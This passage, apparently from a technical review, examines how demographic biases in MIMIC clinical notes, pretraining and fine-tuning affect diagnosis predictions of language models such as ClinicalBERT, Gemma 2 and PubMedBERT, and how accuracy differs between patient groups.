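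Using only the 17 makes the result look stronger than it is. One of them concerns White women, whom the word counts by race cannot test. Of the other 16, 13 contradict the audit's word counts, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Some of these contradictions are counted twice, because the audit compares Black men and Black women with the same count for all Black patients. Counting each combination of word and race once leaves 11, of which nine are contradictions (p about 0.07).

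The word counts seem to come from very few notes. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of about 4.17, and every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76, which suggests that a single occurrence changed the rate by that amount. If so, "refused" appeared three times for Hispanic patients and never for Asian patients. The contradictions for "agreed" and "agitated" in Black patients would each disappear if the word had appeared one fewer time in their notes.

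Soetan reports that all 17 findings survived a correction for multiple comparisons, but some have p-values of about 0.05, so all 17 could survive only if the correction covered no other tests. If it covered the ten or so words in the results for all seven comparison groups, only four findings would survive. These are the lower probabilities of "requested" and "agreed" for Black men and Black women, and they are the audit's best evidence that naming a patient's race changes ClinicalBERT's predictions.

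Even a reliable contradiction would not show that the model created the association. The counts cover all notes on patients whom the hospital recorded as Black, but few notes state the patient's race, as Ahsan and Wallace found for discharge summaries. A masked language model learns which words accompany "black male" mainly from sentences that contain such a phrase, and those sentences may differ from the rest of the notes. ClinicalBERT was also trained on other text before MIMIC-III, so the association could have come from that text.

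Amplification normally means that a model's group difference is in the same direction as the difference in its data, but larger. The audit uses the word for differences in the opposite direction, which do not fit this definition. Its evidence does not show how much of ClinicalBERT's behaviour comes from each of MIMIC-III, earlier pretraining and the model itself.

### Associations in general-purpose models

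Testing models before they are trained on hospital notes avoids some of this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues tested SciBERT before training it on MIMIC-III, by having it fill in where a patient who "became belligerent and violent" was sent. SciBERT filled in "hospital" when the patient was described as "white" or "caucasian", and "prison" when the patient was described as "black", "african" or "african american". MIMIC-III cannot have caused this difference, though it is only a single example.

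Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, ran a larger test on OLMo, a general-purpose language model. They asked it to write 1,000 short descriptions of patients with each condition tested. Women made up 98% of the patients it described with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis, compared with the American figures of 64% and 76% that the researchers cite. In a similar test for race, 69% of the sarcoidosis patients were Black, compared with about 38% of American adults with the disease.

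OLMo's associations therefore have the same direction as real differences in prevalence but are stronger. Part of the exaggeration may come from the task, since a model that describes the most typical patient every time will produce far too many patients from that demographic group. It would not necessarily overestimate that group's share of patients if asked for a number.

To see where OLMo stores demographic information, the researchers ran it on the sentence "The patient is Male", copied its internal activity at the word "Male", and inserted that activity as the model processed the name of a disease. Doing this at one middle layer, with the copied activity at double strength or more, made every patient in the descriptions male and left the rest of the text largely unchanged. Race was harder to change. It involved early and middle layers, and replacing the activity in several layers at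 once worked better than replacing it in one.

They then took 1,000 hospital-course summaries from MIMIC-IV, all for women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed gender, and used the same method to assign each patient a gender or race. OLMo classified patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the assigned gender was female than when it was male. The difference between Black and White patients was 8.25 points, but it varied widely with the wording of the question. When the prompt stated the patient's race, the difference was smaller, at 4.3 points.

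Models also differ in how they interpret indirect signs of race. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three general-purpose models to infer race from annotated MIMIC-III sentences, distributed by PhysioNet, that mentioned only a patient's language or country. Llama 3.1 classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Mistral made only 21 errors in total, mostly by classifying White patients as Black. Russian was the most common language among the White patients, so Llama may have linked Russia with Asia.

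Two models can therefore associate the same proxy in a note with different groups. If a hospital removes the words that one model is most likely to use to infer race, it may leave others that another model uses to infer it, correctly or not.

### Race features in Gemma 2

Ahsan and Wallace provide the most detailed evidence on general pretraining. In each of two versions of Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, they found a single feature that helps to distinguish Black patients from White ones.

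The researchers' sparse autoencoder computes values for about 16,000 features for each word, most of them inactive. The researchers recorded the highest value each feature reached in each MIMIC-III discharge summary. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from these values, and chose the feature that the classifier weighted most heavily.

Ahsan and Wallace also had to relabel many features for medical text. One feature was labelled as relating to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in discharge summaries it responded to heart valve replacements. The race feature responded to some conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as premature labour, and to the words about race, drugs, violence and prison mentioned earlier. They found a similar feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

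The link between these subjects inside Gemma 2 almost certainly comes from general pretraining. Ahsan and Wallace used Google's published weights and a published autoencoder, and gave the model hospital notes only as input, without training it on MIMIC-III. The notes influenced which feature they selected and how well it predicted race, because a feature that responds to "cocaine" helps predict race only if the word is more common in one group's notes. But the same feature already responded to "African-American" and "incarceration" before the model processed the notes.

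Gemma 2's training data probably did not include MIMIC-III text, because the data use agreement bans sharing the notes. The racial associations that such a model has before it is fine-tuned on MIMIC-III labels therefore probably came from other sources.

#### Steering the model

A feature can respond to race without affecting what a model writes. To test for an effect, Ahsan and Wallace increased the feature's value artificially, a method known as steering:

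$$z_r' = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max}$$

Here $z_r$ is the normal value of the race feature, $z_{\max}$ is the highest value of any feature for that input, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The model had to judge from 500 hospital-course summaries in MIMIC-IV whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent.

Steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Asked to state the patient's race as well, the models described the patient as Black in 100% and 78% of their answers, respectively. Steering with features for White patients changed the share of "yes" answers by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

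These effects are very large, but they probably overstate the influence of race alone. The same feature responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so increasing it may have led the model to treat the patient as having a violent history as well as being Black. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the steering strength with a formula that rewarded "yes" answers and penalised garbled text. The comparison with White patients is imperfect too, because they could not find a suitable feature in the same layer and used features from later layers instead.

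They also asked both models to explain each answer and searched the explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", but found none. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from "no" to "yes" after steering and gave the patient's stress, anxiety and medication as the reasons. A clinician could not tell from such explanations that race had affected the answer.

#### Removing the features

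Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether switching the feature off would reduce bias, starting with a simple task in which the model invents a patient with a given condition. For comparison, they also left the feature on and told the model to avoid stereotypes. Each figure is the share of 500 invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
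| History of cocaine abuse | Smaller | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Smaller | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Larger | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off one feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. The shares were still high, which suggests that the model also linked these conditions with Black patients in other ways.

They then tried more realistic tasks. In three, the model read a hospital-course summary from MIMIC-IV and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the same conditions. They gave it two copies of each summary, identical except that one described the patient as African-American and the other as White. They also used Q-Pain, a set of invented cases in which every patient should receive pain medication.

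The stated race made a statistically significant difference in every task. The difference was largest for fibroids, where the odds of "yes" over "no" were about 1.7 times as high for Black patients, compared with about 1.2 times for the other two conditions. On the pain cases, the smaller model was more likely to offer medication to Black patients, and the larger model was less likely to.

Ahsan and Wallace switched off every feature they had identified as related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The racial difference did not change in three of the five tests. It fell only slightly in the other two, by about a tenth for fibroids and a sixth for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Switching off race features in five layers instead of one worked no better.

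An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly reducing the difference in four of the five tests. In the cocaine task it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients. Neither method was reliable across all the tasks.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be concentrated in a few features when a model handles a simple request, but spread across many when it reads a full clinical note. The work on OLMo gives this some support, because information about race was already spread more widely than information about gender in short patient descriptions. Hu and colleagues also found information about race across many internal units in the three models they studied.

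They corrected between 75% and 100% of each model's most common type of error by reversing the effect of selected units. This success is limited because there were only three possible answers and the change suppressed the wrong answer the model had been giving. They did not test whether the same units affect diagnoses.

If race and illness share features, switching off those features could also remove clinical information. For example, a feature that responds to both "African-American" and "cocaine" contains information a doctor may need as well as an association the model should not use.

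## What fine-tuning on MIMIC-III labels carries into a diagnosis model

Fine-tuning on diagnosis codes can add to the associations a model learned in pretraining or overwrite them. In the most direct test of this on MIMIC-III, van Aken and colleagues varied only the patient's stated age, gender or ethnicity in thousands of admission notes and measured how the predictions changed.

### Three models with the same labels

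The study used 48,745 admission notes, 9,829 of them for testing. It compared three BERT-type models, each fine-tuned once to predict discharge diagnoses and once to predict death in hospital. All three had the same architecture and fine-tuning data, so they differed mainly in their pretraining.

| Model | Pretraining | AUROC, diagnoses | AUROC, death |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | General text, then biomedical articles | 0.828 | 0.826 |
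| CORe | As BioBERT, then a task about patient outcomes using clinical notes, case studies and Wikipedia | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical articles only | 0.838 | 0.843 |

Van Aken and colleagues collected the phrases that describe patients in the training notes and used them to rewrite the test notes. To make every patient female, for example, a program replaced the gender word and all the pronouns in notes about men and left notes about women unchanged. Each version of the test set therefore contains the same 9,829 illnesses. The researchers did not score the predictions as right or wrong, because the recorded codes may reflect biased care.

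For each diagnosis, they averaged the predicted probability over all the notes and compared each group with the others:

$$c_i = p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the average probability when every patient belongs to group $i$, and $N$ is the number of other groups. They calculated the same quantity from the recorded rates in the training data to show how much of each difference the models reproduced.

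### Gender

The gender differences in the training data were about ten times as large as those in the models' predictions. For example, chronic ischaemic heart disease was more common among men in the data, but the predictions reflected this only weakly. BioBERT's clearest gender effect was a lower predicted probability of urinary tract disorders for men, which has an anatomical explanation.

The factor of ten probably overstates how much the difference between men and women shrank. The comparison includes a third group, transgender patients, with only seven patients in the training data and no recorded cases of many diagnoses. If a diagnosis had a rate of 38% in men, 26% in women and 0% in the seven transgender patients, the formula would give +25 points for men, +7 for women and −32 for transgender patients. Women would appear above average even though their rate is 12 points below men's,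 and the largest deviation would come from seven people. The predictions for the three groups are much closer together, so they do not have this distortion.

The predicted risk of death moved very little, whichever characteristic the researchers changed:

| Patient described as | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 33.5% | 23.9% | 11.9% |
| Male | 33.3% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Transgender | 32.6% | 22.9% | 11.7% |
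| No ethnicity stated | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| White | 32.9% | 23.5% | 11.9% |
| African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |
| Hispanic | 33.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Asian | 33.0% | 23.8% | 11.8% |

The table also shows that the models differ in their average predicted risk of death, which AUROC does not measure. About 11.5% of adult admissions in MIMIC-III end in death, so BioBERT's average prediction is close to the real rate, while PubMedBERT's is almost three times that rate. PubMedBERT still has the best AUROC because it ranks patients well by risk.

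### The seven transgender patients

All three models predicted a lower risk of death for patients described as transgender. Van Aken and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the seven transgender patients in the training data were young. If so, the models could underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient.

PubMedBERT also gave transgender patients lower probabilities for most diagnoses, with exceptions such as cardiac dysrhythmias and drug abuse. This matches the group's low recorded rates in the training data, which are mostly due to chance. The training data for CORe and BioBERT included the same seven notes, but their predictions changed much less, so the labels alone cannot explain PubMedBERT's larger change. Pretraining or randomness in fine-tuning may have given the word "transgender" more influence in PubMedBERT.

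### Age

Age had a much more consistent effect on the predicted diagnoses. The researchers tried every age from 18 to 89, plus the label that MIMIC-III uses for patients over 90, and plotted the results for eight diagnoses. In all three models, the probability of acute kidney failure rose with age and the probability of drug abuse fell. The trends were mostly weaker versions of those in the training data.

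The predicted probabilities did not change smoothly with age, however. The models gave a higher probability of cardiac dysrhythmias at 73 than at 74, although there is no medical reason for the difference. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that the models treat each age as a separate word, so they learn about age 73 from the patients who were 73. When there are few patients of a given age, some of what the model inherits is noise.

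The models differed in how age affected their predictions of death. CORe's predictions closely followed the pattern in the training data, including its accidental peaks and dips. PubMedBERT's rose slightly after 60 and more steeply after 90, while age affected BioBERT's only for patients over 90. BioBERT used age when predicting diagnoses, however, so a model's use of a characteristic in one task does not reliably indicate its use in another.

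### Ethnicity

Stating a patient's ethnicity in a note strongly changed PubMedBERT's predicted diagnoses. The model assigned higher probabilities to hypertension and drug abuse for African American patients and to unspecified anaemia for Hispanic patients. It predicted several other diagnoses, including chronic kidney disease, more often when the note gave no ethnicity.

CORe and BioBERT showed smaller differences overall, but in both models the words "African American" lowered the predictions for many diagnoses. The effect was stronger in CORe. Van Aken and colleagues warn that this could disadvantage Black patients, because a doctor relying on either model would receive fewer warnings about them.

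This general drop does not seem to be simply inherited from the labels. Shim and colleagues found no noticeable difference between ethnic groups in the number of codes per discharge summary, so training on Black patients' labels would not obviously lead a model to predict fewer diagnoses overall. A more likely source is the small set of notes that mention ethnicity, which may differ from other notes in length, author or type of patient. The drop could also come from pretraining.

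The researchers describe PubMedBERT as the model most sensitive to gender and ethnicity, and they find this alarming because it is also the most accurate. Their results for diagnoses support the description, but their results for deaths do not. CORe's predicted risk of death differs by 0.6 points between men and women and by up to 0.4 points between ethnic groups, compared with 0.2 points for PubMedBERT in both cases. The researchers also tested only one fine-tuned copy of each model. Amir and colleagues had shown on MIMIC-III that a different random seed can change a model's accuracy for particular groups, so some of the variation between models may not come from pretraining.

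### Small edits and large group differences

A model can reproduce a group difference in full and still barely react when someone edits the patient's group. Researchers can measure two gaps for a model $f$:

$$\Delta_{\text{group}} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{men}} f(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{women}} f(x)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{all notes}} \left[ f(x^{\text{male}}) - f(x^{\text{female}}) \right]$$

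The first compares real men with real women, whose notes differ in many ways. The second compares two versions of the same note.

Suppose that 40% of men's admission notes and 20% of women's mention a history of heart disease. For both genders, 80% of patients with such a history and 15% of those without it receive the code for coronary atherosclerosis. The recorded rate is then 41% for men and 28% for women. A model that learns these relationships perfectly will predict the code more often for men, with a $\Delta_{\text{group}}$ of 13 percentage points. But gender adds no information once the history is known, so changing "man" to "woman" has no effect and $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is zero.

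The recorded rates that van Aken and colleagues plotted are comparable to the first gap, while their models' predictions measure the second. The second gap would be somewhat smaller than the first even in a model that had inherited all of the label imbalance, because the rest of the note already accounts for part of the difference. The result from van Aken and colleagues shows that the group stated in a note has a small average effect on the models' predictions, but not how far those predictions differ between real groups of patients.

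A patient's group matters most when the symptoms are ambiguous, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed. An average over thousands of notes can hide this, because the evidence for or against most diagnoses is clear in most notes.

Suppose 95 of 100 patients have almost no sign of a disease, and a model gives each a probability of 1%. The other five have ambiguous symptoms and a probability of 40%. Switching every patient to a group in which the odds of the diagnosis are 2.11 times lower, as in the earlier example of groups A and B, lowers the probability by half a percentage point for each of the 95 clear cases and to 24% for each of the five ambiguous ones. The average drop is only 1.3 points, but at a warning threshold of 30%, the model no longer flags any of the five ambiguous patients.

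Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If an edit raises the prediction by 10 points for half the patients and lowers it by 10 points for the rest, the average change is zero. Reporting the distribution of changes, or the share of notes that cross a threshold, would reveal both problems.

### How much a neutral edit changes

Counting changed answers can overstate a model's sensitivity to gender, because language models also change their answers after edits that should not matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the result is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

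They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of clinical cases that other researchers had used to show that models react to gender and writing style. After allowing for the effect of paraphrasing, they found significant results in 5 of 120 tests, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The method can still find real bias, since it detected a clear gender effect when the task was to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

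This criticism applies strongly to *Beyond Accuracy*, in which Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a description such as "a 45-year-old Black male" in front of 150 exam questions. Six models changed 20.3% of their answers. The study had no paraphrase baseline, and the program used an age of 45 whenever a question did not open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn. Some of the changed answers may therefore be reasonable responses to confusing questions.

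The MIMIC-III experiment is less exposed to the problem because it averaged signed changes over 9,829 notes, so random effects of rewording largely cancel. Averaging does not remove systematic effects, however, and mentioning any of the four ethnicities lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models. In CORe, adding "White" lowered it by 0.8 points, twice the largest gap between any two ethnic groups, so the prediction depended partly on whether the note mentioned ethnicity at all.

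### Pretrained associations and fine-tuning data

If a fine-tuned model treats groups differently, the cause could be its pretraining or its fine-tuning data. Researchers disagree about which matters more. The bias transfer hypothesis is that biases learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning and affect the final task. The main tests of this hypothesis used images, biographies and online comments, so they apply to medical records only by analogy.

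#### The case for transfer

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* by Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) starts with an argument about gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts a model's weights. For a simple linear classifier, the gradient from one training example is

$$\nabla \ell = \left( \sigma(w^{\top} x_i) - y_i \right) x_i$$

The part in brackets is the prediction error, a single number, so each update is a multiple of the input $x_i$. If a feature equals zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. For example, if a word has a pretrained weight of 2 and appears in no fine-tuning note, its weight is still 2 after fine-tuning. When the word then appears in a new patient's note, it multiplies that patient's odds of the diagnosis by about 7.4.

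The full argument applies to any combination of features that the fine-tuning examples leave untouched. Such a combination must exist if there are fewer examples than features. MIMIC-III 50 has 8,066 training summaries and a BERT-sized encoder produces 768 numbers per note, so a simple classifier on top of it probably has few untouched combinations. But fine-tuning still does very little to correct a feature that appears in only seven notes.

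Salman and colleagues tested the idea by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and pretraining a network on it. They then adapted the network to other image tasks that had no yellow squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused errors. The effect was strong when they trained only the network's last layer and weaker when they trained all the weights. Putting the square on more of the pretraining pictures did not consistently increase the effect after fine-tuning.

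Yellow squares were then added at random to the fine-tuning images, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the association when all the weights could change, but only part of it when the network was frozen.

A test on photographs of faces is closer to the demographic problem. The researchers pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones, on photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. They then fine-tuned it on women only, half old and half young. The network still tended to classify men as old, whether or not they had frozen it. When they froze it, the tendency persisted even after fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age.

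#### The case for the fine-tuning data

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion for text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict which of 28 occupations a person held from more than 400,000 online biographies. The pronouns had been removed, but other words still hinted at gender. They measured bias as recall for women divided by recall for men in each occupation.

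The researchers altered the pretrained model and fine-tuned it again. One version had random noise in its word vectors, one had an estimated bias direction removed, and one had no pretraining at all. The bias after fine-tuning hardly changed. The classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones, however strongly the researchers corrected the word vectors. Across occupations, these ratios for the model without pretraining correlated at 0.93 with those for the normal model.

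A regression suggested that the bias came mainly from the fine-tuning data. When the share of women in an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, the recall ratio was 6.5% higher. Reducing the pretrained model's gender association by the amount the correction achieved for nurses changed the ratio by only 0.5%. The pretrained and fine-tuned models' biases correlated across occupations (0.43), but mostly because the pretraining and fine-tuning texts reflect the same social patterns.

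Balancing the data would not necessarily solve the problem. When Steed and colleagues equalised the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pretrained model's bias stayed almost the same. A balanced sample still contains the same differences in how people describe men and women in the same occupation, such as male and female surgeons.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated these tests with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They too found that the fine-tuning data mattered more than pretraining and that resampling did not help. But removing the 75 common words most closely related to "he" or "she" reduced the bias in every occupation, which suggests that much of the gender difference reached the classifier through proxies in the biographies.

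#### Where the two sides agree

A second experiment by Steed and colleagues partly reconciles the two positions. They trained RoBERTa to detect abusive comments after removing every comment that mentioned certain groups, such as gay or Jewish people, so the classifier learned nothing about the words for these groups during fine-tuning. Its pattern of false alarms still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern, compared with only 0.09 for a model without pretraining.

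When the fine-tuning data contain no information about a group, the model relies on the association it learned in pretraining, as expected from the gradient argument. Fine-tuning usually has more influence if the data include many examples of the group.

An earlier study shows that changes to an encoder can survive fine-tuning even on data that do mention the groups. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first trained a hate-speech detector with a penalty for relying on group names, then fine-tuned it on new examples without the penalty. A combined measure of false-alarm gaps between groups was 10.0, compared with 17.7 for a model never trained with the penalty. Applying the penalty during the final fine-tuning lowered the measure further, to 4.8.

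This result may differ from that of Steed and colleagues because the type of change was different. When one direction is removed from the word vectors, the rest of the encoder can still reconstruct gender from other clues. Jin and colleagues retrained the entire encoder on a closely related task, so later fine-tuning was less likely to undo the change.

For MIMIC-III, this suggests that the labels should have more influence than pretraining for age and gender, which most notes state, and less for groups that the notes seldom mention. The diagnosis results of van Aken and colleagues fit this pattern. Their three models, which had the same labels but different pretraining, gave similar results for age but not for ethnicity or transgender patients. The models' differing results on age and death are an exception.

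### Large language models fine-tuned on MIMIC data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fine-tuned a large language model on MIMIC-III diagnosis labels and then compared demographic groups. Soetan's audit tested ClinicalBERT on MIMIC-III notes, but before any diagnosis fine-tuning. The closest recent experiments use MIMIC-IV and predict outcomes other than diagnoses.

Many of today's models are too large for most hospitals to retrain in full, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$:

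$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns and a typical rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 entries, while $W$ has 16.8 million. LoRA therefore lies between a frozen encoder and full fine-tuning, and it might preserve more of the pretrained associations than full fine-tuning does. In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on image and text tasks. They found that LoRA made differences between groups worse in some cases, but they found no consistent pattern.

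#### Emergency triage and opioid prescriptions

*mFARM* by Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) is the most relevant test on MIMIC-IV. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two yes-or-no questions: whether an emergency patient needed immediate attention (6,800 cases) and whether a hospital patient should receive opioids (1,812 cases). They wrote 13 versions of each case, one with no race or gender and 12 with different combinations of the two.

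The fairness score combines five measures of how much the predicted probabilities depend on the stated group, and a score of 1 means no detectable difference. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in all eight tests. Fairness rose in four of them and fell in the other four, although one of the drops was negligible.

| Task | Model | Fairness before | Fairness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
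| Triage | BioLlama | 0.847 | 0.883 | 0.492 | 0.738 |
| Triage | Qwen | 0.690 | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.742 |
| Triage | Mistral | 0.916 | 0.675 | 0.513 | 0.732 |
| Triage | BioMistral | 0.474 | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.737 |
| Opioids | BioLlama | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.512 | 0.854 |
| Opioids | Qwen | 0.669 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.871 |
| Opioids | Mistral | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.500 | 0.852 |
| Opioids | BioMistral | 0.795 | 0.670 | 0.742 | 0.866 |

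The paper's main comparison lists Mistral's original fairness score for triage as 0.716, but two other tables list it as 0.916. The higher figure must be right, because only it produces the reported combined fairness and accuracy score. Fine-tuning therefore lowered Mistral's fairness score by 0.24, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the declines as rare and slight.

A model can score high before fine-tuning because it gives every patient the same answer, regardless of race. Several models had an accuracy of about 50% on a set that was half "yes" and half "no", and the original models often gave the same answer to every case.

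The experiment is a weak test of inheritance for two further reasons. The researchers made all the groups the same size before training, so the experiment cannot show what happens when one group is much larger than the others. The training data also seem to have included all 13 versions of each case with the same correct answer. If so, the training examples directly showed that race and gender did not affect the answer, which MIMIC-III's labels would not do.

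When the researchers cut each case down to the patient's age and main complaint, all eight fairness scores for the original models fell, from between 0.47 and 0.92 to between 0 and 0.33. This drop would be expected if the stated demographic group matters more when there is less clinical evidence, though these models had not yet been fine-tuned on the task.

#### Length of stay

In the first version of *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned large language models on MIMIC-IV admission information to predict how long patients would stay in hospital. They then edited the patients' demographics and vital signs. Changing a vital sign, such as blood pressure, changed the fine-tuned models' predictions less than 1% of the time. The researchers describe these models as more stable but less responsive to clinically important changes.

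Much of this stability may come from models that had learned very little. On simplified notes, three of the fine-tuned models had an accuracy of 72.2% and a macro-F1 of 0.21. A model that always chose the same one of the four possible answers would get exactly these scores if that answer was right for 72.2% of patients. It would also pass any test of demographic bias that measures only whether answers change.

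A later version of the paper tested eight models without fine-tuning. Age had the largest effect on predicted length of stay. Gender and race had smaller effects on average, but some edits changed up to 23% of answers. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for White, Asian and female patients. These associations existed before any training on MIMIC labels.

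#### Related work

Other recent studies use a different type of data or avoid fine-tuning. *FairLLaVA* (2026) describes parameter-efficient fine-tuning on MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays and reports, and penalises a model's score for gaps by race, age and gender. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) uses MIMIC-IV but changes only the prompt. *CLIMB* (2024), a benchmark of clinical bias, found that medically adapted models were more sensitive to changes in patient demographics than the general models they came from, but the differences were not statistically significant.

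### Conditions for inheritance

A difference in MIMIC-III's recorded rates is most likely to affect a model's prediction for a particular patient under five conditions.

| Condition | What happens without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The note states or reveals the patient's group | The model has to use one pattern for everyone | Jones and colleagues, on medical images |
| The clinical evidence is ambiguous | Strong evidence outweighs the group | Bayes' rule; fairness scores on shortened notes in Adappanavar and colleagues |
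| Recorded rates differ between groups even among patients with similar notes | The labels give the model no reason to use the group itself | Regression by Steed and colleagues |
| The group has enough cases | The model learns chance patterns or relies on pretraining or other groups | The seven transgender patients in van Aken and colleagues |
| Training can change the relevant weights | Associations from pretraining are more likely to survive | Frozen and fully trained networks in Salman and colleagues |

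Full fine-tuning makes it easier for a model to unlearn an association it learned in pretraining, but also easier for it to learn one from the labels.

In MIMIC-III, coronary atherosclerosis has a much lower recorded rate in women than in men, and the training data contain thousands of women. If that difference persists among patients with similar symptoms, a fully fine-tuned model will probably give a woman admitted with vague chest pain a lower probability of the disease than it would give a man whose note is otherwise the same. This applies when the admission note states the patient's gender and the symptoms fit several diagnoses. Once a discharge summary reports a blocked coronary artery, the patient's gender should make almost no difference.

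The training data contains only a handful of cases of Asian patients with a rare diagnosis, and the note may not mention ethnicity. The model's prediction for such a patient will therefore depend mostly on pretraining and on patterns from other patients.

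## Differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups

Researchers compare a model's predictions with the recorded codes, separately for each group, to find out how many real cases it misses in each. Editing the group stated in a note does not provide this information.

### Recall, parity and specificity gaps

Zhang and colleagues measured three gaps, all based on four counts for each group. True positives (TP) are admissions with the code that the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are flagged admissions without the code, and true negatives (TN) are the rest. For a group with $N$ admissions, these counts give three rates:

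$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{share flagged} = \frac{TP+FP}{N} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

The recall gap is the first group's recall minus the second group's. The parity gap is the same difference in the share of each group that the model flags, and the specificity gap is the same difference in specificity.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 admissions in each group:

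| | Men | Women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code present, flagged (TP) | 150 | 60 | |
| Code present, missed (FN) | 50 | 40 | |
| Code absent, flagged (FP) | 80 | 45 | |
| Code absent, not flagged (TN) | 720 | 855 | |
| Recall | 75% | 60% | +15 |
| Share flagged | 23% | 10.5% | +12.5 |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% | −5 |

The code is twice as common in men, so even a perfect model would have a parity gap of 10 points. Zhang and colleagues give most weight to the recall gap, because they consider a missed diagnosis worse than a false alarm.

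Recall and specificity are more informative together. Men in the example have higher recall and lower specificity, as they would if the model flagged them more readily. Lowering the cut-off for women would shrink both gaps. If a group has both lower recall and lower specificity, the model is worse at distinguishing that group's cases from its other patients, and moving the cut-off would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

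The recall and specificity gaps are calculated as if the codes were correct, while the parity gap depends only on which admissions the model flags. If coders leave out a diagnosis that the model correctly flags, the flag counts as a false positive and lowers specificity.

### Accuracy by group in MIMIC-III 50

Shim and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an older design than the pretrained language models, on MIMIC-III 50. Its sample-averaged F1 on the 1,729 test summaries was 60.6%. The table also shows the share of each patient's codes that the model missed and the share of absent codes that it wrongly predicted.

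| Group | Sample F1 | Codes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 59.7% | 39.7% | 4.3% |
| Men | 61.4% | 38.0% | 4.2% |
| Age 18–29 | 48.2% | 46.2% | 2.9% |
| Age 30–49 | 52.4% | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Age 50–69 | 60.9% | 39.5% | 3.9% |
| Age 70–89 | 63.6% | 35.7% | 5.0% |
| Age 90 and over | 65.0% | 34.1% | 4.4% |
| White | 60.8% | 38.7% | 4.2% |
| Black | 61.7% | 37.0% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic | 56.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
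| Asian | 59.3% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Other ethnicity | 60.7% | 39.3% | 4.5% |
| Medicare | 62.5% | 37.0% | 4.7% |
| Private insurance | 59.0% | 40.7% | 3.4% |
| Medicaid | 57.8% | 41.0% | 3.6% |
| Other insurance | 50.5% | 46.9% | 4.2% |

The paper's formula for false alarms is one minus precision, which would give values of around 40%. The reported figures don't match this, so they must be ordinary false-positive rates.

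F1 scores differed significantly by age and by type of insurance (p < 0.001 for both). The difference between men and women was not quite significant (p = 0.056), and the differences between ethnic groups were far from significant.

The age pattern seems mostly to reflect the model flagging codes more readily in older patients. It missed fewer of their codes but raised more false alarms, and the same is true of Medicare patients compared with privately insured ones. Bayes' rule predicts this for groups whose codes are recorded more often. Hispanic patients do not fit this pattern, because the model missed more of their codes than of White patients' codes at the same false-alarm rate.

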